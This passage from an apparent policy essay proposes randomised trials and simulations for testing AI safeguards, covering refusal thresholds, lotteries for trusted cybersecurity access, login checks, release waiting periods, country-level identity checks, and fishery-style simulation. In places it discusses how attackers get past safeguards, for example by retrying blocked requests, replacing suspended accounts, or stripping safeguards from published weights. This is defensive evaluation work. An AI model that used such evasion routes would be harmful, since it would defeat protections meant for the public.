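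Suppose 20 per cent of people abandon their task when the stronger model answers. Under the strict threshold, that share would stay at 20 per cent if people make do with the fallback, or rise to about 23 per cent if more of them give up. Analysts would need about 3,000 such first requests per arm. If one account in 20 makes one within four weeks, the developer would have to enrol 60,000 accounts per arm. It could decide beforehand to loosen the threshold for everyone if the measured difference is at least 1.5 percentage points. This rule would lead to the wrong decision about 8 per cent of the time, whichever hypothesis is true.

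A difference of three points is plausible. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated the effect of refusals from existing records, using the fact that a model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. The records covered 15 models, and 13 combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 points. The other six showed no clear effect. These were outright refusals of riskier requests, so a fallback that still gives an answer may put off fewer people.

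Kireyev's method requires no experiment, but it assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the refusal and the user's next step. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used a data set of 412 million Facebook comments to compare those that scored just above Facebook's threshold for deletion with those just below it. It found that people whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less often afterwards. An AI developer could compare what users do after requests that score on either side of its own threshold, such as 0.29 and 0.31. The result would apply only near the existing threshold, but the developer would not have to change the safeguard to get it.

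Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also explain that a randomised trial of moderation is risky because some harmful comments would stay up and malicious users could exploit the gaps. In the design above, the second classifier limits that risk, and staff would read a daily sample of the newly allowed answers. If any of them gave real help to an attacker, the developer would restore the strict threshold for that kind of request.

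The trial could not show how attackers would respond to a looser safeguard, because it excludes their requests. It would measure only the benefit of blocking less, so the developer would have to judge the risk from the sampled answers and from laboratory tests.

### A full protocol for trusted access

People accept a lottery more readily when supply is limited. When Microsoft introduced Copilot, an AI assistant built into its office software, each company could buy at most 300 licences. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used this shortage to run a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, in which a random half received a licence for six months. Those with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the others, but their time in meetings did not change significantly.

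Trusted access to the strongest AI models is scarce too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for security professionals. The middle level is for teams authorized to test systems by attacking them. Anthropic aims to review applications for this level within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays.

Suppose 400 organisations have passed a developer's vetting, but the developer can set up and monitor only 200 of them over the next 12 weeks. It could spend the following year's budget either on admitting more organisations or on engineers to help them repair flaws. The better choice depends on whether organisations have more trouble finding flaws or repairing them. Early results from Project Glasswing suggested that repairs were the main difficulty, but there was no comparison group.

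| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Assignment | A public lottery within each industry: 200 organisations now, 200 in 12 weeks |
| Outcome | Serious flaws open at week 12 in three systems that each organisation names before the lottery |
| Measurement | Outside testers who do not know which organisations have access |
| Prediction if finding flaws is the obstacle | 40 open flaws without access, 28 with it |
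| Prediction if repairing them is the obstacle | 40 open flaws without access, 38 with it |
| Decision rule | Expand access if the admitted group averages at least 5 fewer open flaws; otherwise pay for repairs |
| If testers examine fewer than 150 organisations in either group | Treat the result as inconclusive and split the budget |

The threshold is 5 because the developer expects that spending the same money on repair engineers would close about five flaws per organisation. The waiting group gets access after 12 weeks whatever the result.

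Reported repairs would be a poor measure, because admitted organisations would find more flaws to report. The testers should use the same tools for both groups, and those tools should not include the model under trial. Testers who used that model would tend to miss the same flaws as the admitted organisations, which would make access look better than it is.

Some organisations won't use the model they receive. In the Microsoft trial, 10 per cent of workers with a licence never used it, and some in the comparison group got one anyway. Suppose that 20 per cent of admitted organisations don't use the model, and 10 per cent of those waiting get a similar one elsewhere. The expected difference of 12 flaws then shrinks to 8.4, and the expected difference of 2 flaws shrinks to 1.4.

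If the number of open flaws has a standard deviation of 25 across organisations, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 2.5. The rule would then lead to the wrong decision 7 to 9 per cent of the time. With 50 organisations in each group, it would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Differences between organisations can be large. At the 66 firms in the Microsoft trial, average use of Copilot ranged from 6 to 75 per cent of weeks.

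Analysts have to count every organisation in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if it never used the model. If they dropped the non-users, they would be comparing the keener admitted organisations with everyone in the waiting group. Dropouts could also spoil the comparison, and the OpenAI and MIT trial lost 61 per cent of its participants. The developer can reduce dropout by making the final test a condition of entering the lottery. Both groups have a reason to agree, because the testers will share the findings with them.

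Organisations whose failure would endanger many people should skip the lottery and get access at once. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that most firms in the Microsoft trial similarly kept their highest-priority workers out of the experiment, because participants had only a 50 per cent chance of a licence. The lottery's results may not apply to the organisations that skip it.

The developer also needs rules for stopping:

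- If a waiting organisation comes under serious attack, it gets access immediately. Analysts still count it in the waiting group.
- If someone steals an admitted organisation's access, the developer suspends that organisation.
- If the developer finds deliberate misuse at two organisations, it pauses the whole trial and reviews its vetting.
- Good early results are not a reason to stop, because a lucky few weeks could then decide the outcome.

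This trial could not show whether access prevents attacks, because 400 organisations would suffer too few serious attacks in 12 weeks to compare. It also could not show whether the same access would be safe for the public, because every participant has passed vetting. It would understate the benefit of access if admitted organisations repaired software that the waiting ones also use. The lottery adds no delay on average, because half of the organisations would have to wait anyway, but some will wait longer than if the developer had ranked them by importance.

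### Different checks for different organisations

On 15 December 2026, Anthropic will tighten the rules for the lowest level of its cybersecurity programme. Organisations will need a login method that resists phishing and will no longer be able to use long-lived access keys to connect their software to the model. The change applies to everyone on the same day.

Stricter checks might mainly stop thieves, or mainly drive away small organisations that lack the staff to comply. A developer could phase in the checks by lottery, with 500 organisations switching immediately and 500 switching eight weeks later. With groups of that size, it could reliably detect a fall from 90 to 84 per cent in the share of organisations still active.

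Real thefts would probably be too rare to compare. Instead, testers could try to steal access from organisations that had agreed to be tested, for example with fake login pages, and count how often they succeeded. The developer could decide beforehand to keep the stricter checks if they at least halved successful thefts and fewer than 6 per cent of organisations left because of them. If a real thief exploited a weakness that the stricter checks would have closed, the developer would end the trial and move every organisation to those checks.

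The same approach works for monitoring. Staff could review suspicious activity within a day in one arm and within a week in the other, while testers plant harmless imitations of attacks in both. About 150 imitations per arm would be enough to tell a 60 per cent detection rate from a 75 per cent one.

Testers can only imitate the methods they know. A real attacker might bribe an employee or set up a front company that passes every check, and the trial would not test either method.

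### Waiting periods for minor models

A minor model is one that adds little to the dangerous abilities of models already available. Vetted partners could have either 10 or 30 days, chosen by lottery, to use such a model to find and repair flaws before its public release.

The developer can answer part of the question without an experiment, by counting how many repairs are complete by day 10 of any 30-day wait. But partners who know they have only 10 days may work faster, and the developer can find out whether they do only by setting the shorter deadline.

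Suppose partners with 30 days repair 60 per cent of the flaws they find. If repairs are limited by the time available, partners with 10 days might repair 30 per cent. If partners work to the deadline, they might repair 55 per cent. The developer could choose the longer wait if the measured difference in repair rates is at least 17.5 points, midway between the predicted differences of 30 and 5 points. If results vary between models with a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial with 12 models would have about an 8 per cent chance of leading to the wrong decision.

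Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. At that pace, one developer would need about two and a half years to accumulate twelve models, and three developers working together would need about 10 months.

A model would leave the trial if testers or partners found it had a serious ability that no public model shared, and the developer would decide separately how long to wait. The trial would therefore provide little evidence about major models, for which the length of the wait matters most, and it would not show whether the additional repairs prevented any attacks.

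### Different rules across countries

A developer might want to know whether checking the identity of everyone who opens an account reduces fraud. Scammers may give up when asked for identification, or they may pretend to be in another country. The developer could sort 40 countries into 20 pairs of similar countries and toss a coin for each pair to decide which country gets the check now and which gets it a year later. No country would lose a safeguard it already had.

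The developer would measure the outcome by counting the accounts that the same monitoring system caught committing fraud. Under both hypotheses, this number would fall in the checked countries relative to the others. To tell the hypotheses apart, the developer would also have to see whether fraud in the unchecked countries rose above its earlier trend. If the rise exceeded 50 per cent, the developer would end the trial and introduce the check everywhere.

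Even with 40 countries, the trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 27 per cent or more, assuming a country's fraud rate typically changes by about 30 per cent in a year for other reasons. Changes in policing or a new kind of scam could easily cause part of such a difference. The trial could not measure the check's effect on more capable attackers, who can hide their location more easily. National governments might also object or impose checks of their own.

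For most nationwide rules, analysts would do better to study the natural experiments governments already create and to publish competing predictions before each new rule takes effect.

### Releases that no experiment can contain

Publishing a model's weights meets neither of the earlier conditions for a safe small trial: that any harm stays within the treated group, and that the developer can reverse it. Suppose a developer gave the weights to 100 applicants chosen at random. If any of them posted a copy online, the comparison group and everyone else could get it too. A stopping rule would not help, because the developer could not get the copies back.

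A contract that forbids copying would make this a form of trusted access, but a single leak would turn it into full publication. Developers can learn some of what they need in safer ways. Testers can try to remove a model's safeguards before its weights leave the company, and researchers can study how people use weights that other developers have already published.

The other clear case is a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help a person trying to develop a biological weapon, with abilities unavailable elsewhere. A hypothetical trial might lift the model's biology safeguards for 5 million users chosen at random from 500 million. If one user in 10 million would attempt such a weapon, there would be a 39 per cent chance that the trial gave at least one such person access without the safeguards.

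A stopping rule would offer little protection here because it would halt the trial only after the harm had occurred. The trial might also end without an incident while someone was still preparing an attack, and the developer might then extend the looser rule to everyone.

Developers can still study the benefits of such models with a much smaller group. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions after considering, among other things, their biosafety and security controls. If more laboratories qualified than OpenAI could admit, a lottery among them could show how much access speeds up their research. The risk would depend on the vetting and each laboratory's security, so the developer should leave out any ability that one dishonest employee could use to kill large numbers of people.

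### Trying rules in simulation first

Fishery scientists also manage some populations on which experiments would be too slow or too risky. Bowhead whales, for example, can live for more than 100 years. In these cases scientists often use management strategy evaluation, in which they test rules on simulated populations before applying them to real ones.

*Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) describes how the method works. Analysts and managers first agree on measurable objectives and list what they are unsure of. The analysts then build several "operating models", each a virtual fishery that reflects a different view of how the real one works. Each model also simulates the surveys, including their errors. Managers propose candidate rules for turning survey results into catch limits, and the analysts run every rule in every model.

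In each simulated year, the analysts calculate the catch limit from the imperfect survey data alone, and the virtual stock responds. They then use the next survey to calculate a new limit, and repeat this for many years. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) notes that analysts can also simulate failures to follow the rule, such as illegal or unreported catches. Managers compare the results and look for a rule that performs acceptably in all the plausible models.

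South African managers pioneered the method for anchovy. The International Whaling Commission has used it since the late 1980s.

A much simplified example shows what the method might offer for AI release rules. In the earlier classifier example, a strict threshold stops 90 per cent of dangerous requests and a loose one stops 70 per cent. Suppose the developer is considering a third rule that keeps the strict threshold and suspends any account after three blocked requests. The table gives the number of successful attackers out of 100 under three assumptions about how they behave.

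| Rule | Attackers give up after one block | They make up to 20 attempts from one account | They make up to 20 attempts and can replace suspended accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Strict threshold | 10 | 88 | 88 |
| Strict threshold with suspension | 10 | 27 | 88 |

Suspending accounts helps a great deal in one case and not at all in the other two, so its value depends on how easily attackers can replace an account. The developer could investigate this with a trial of identity checks.

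A developer can also calculate, without blocking anyone, how often the rule would suspend harmless users. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, an engineer who sends 300 a month has about a 58 per cent chance of being blocked at least three times that month and therefore suspended.

A proper evaluation would simulate many months of operation. The simulated developer would know only how many alerts it had received, not how many attacks had succeeded, and would use that count to adjust the threshold while attackers changed their methods. The simulation would also include mistakes, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company failed to notice.

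Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, proposes testing AI regulations in simulations that include the people and companies affected. Paz expects the simulations to reveal unintended consequences, not to make accurate predictions. This aim seems right, because developers would have to guess much of how attackers behave, whereas fishery scientists can fit their operating models for most major fish stocks to decades of catches and surveys. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations would help simulate only the AI model's behavior.

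Simulation is therefore most useful before an experiment, when developers can use it to reject rules that do badly under every plausible account and identify which uncertainties would change the decision. It cannot show which account is true, or that a model able to cause a catastrophe is safe to release. Punt and colleagues warn that a poorly conducted evaluation may be less useful than conventional advice based on the best available assessment.

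They also recommend scheduling formal reviews and stating in advance the "exceptional circumstances" in which managers may override the rule. Managers of Pacific sardine used a simulation-tested rule from 1998 until 2012 and had to revise it after new data changed the estimated link between the environment and the survival of young fish. Exceptional circumstances for an AI release rule could include an open model that matches the developer's best, or attack software that defeats a safeguard much more often than any simulated attacker did.
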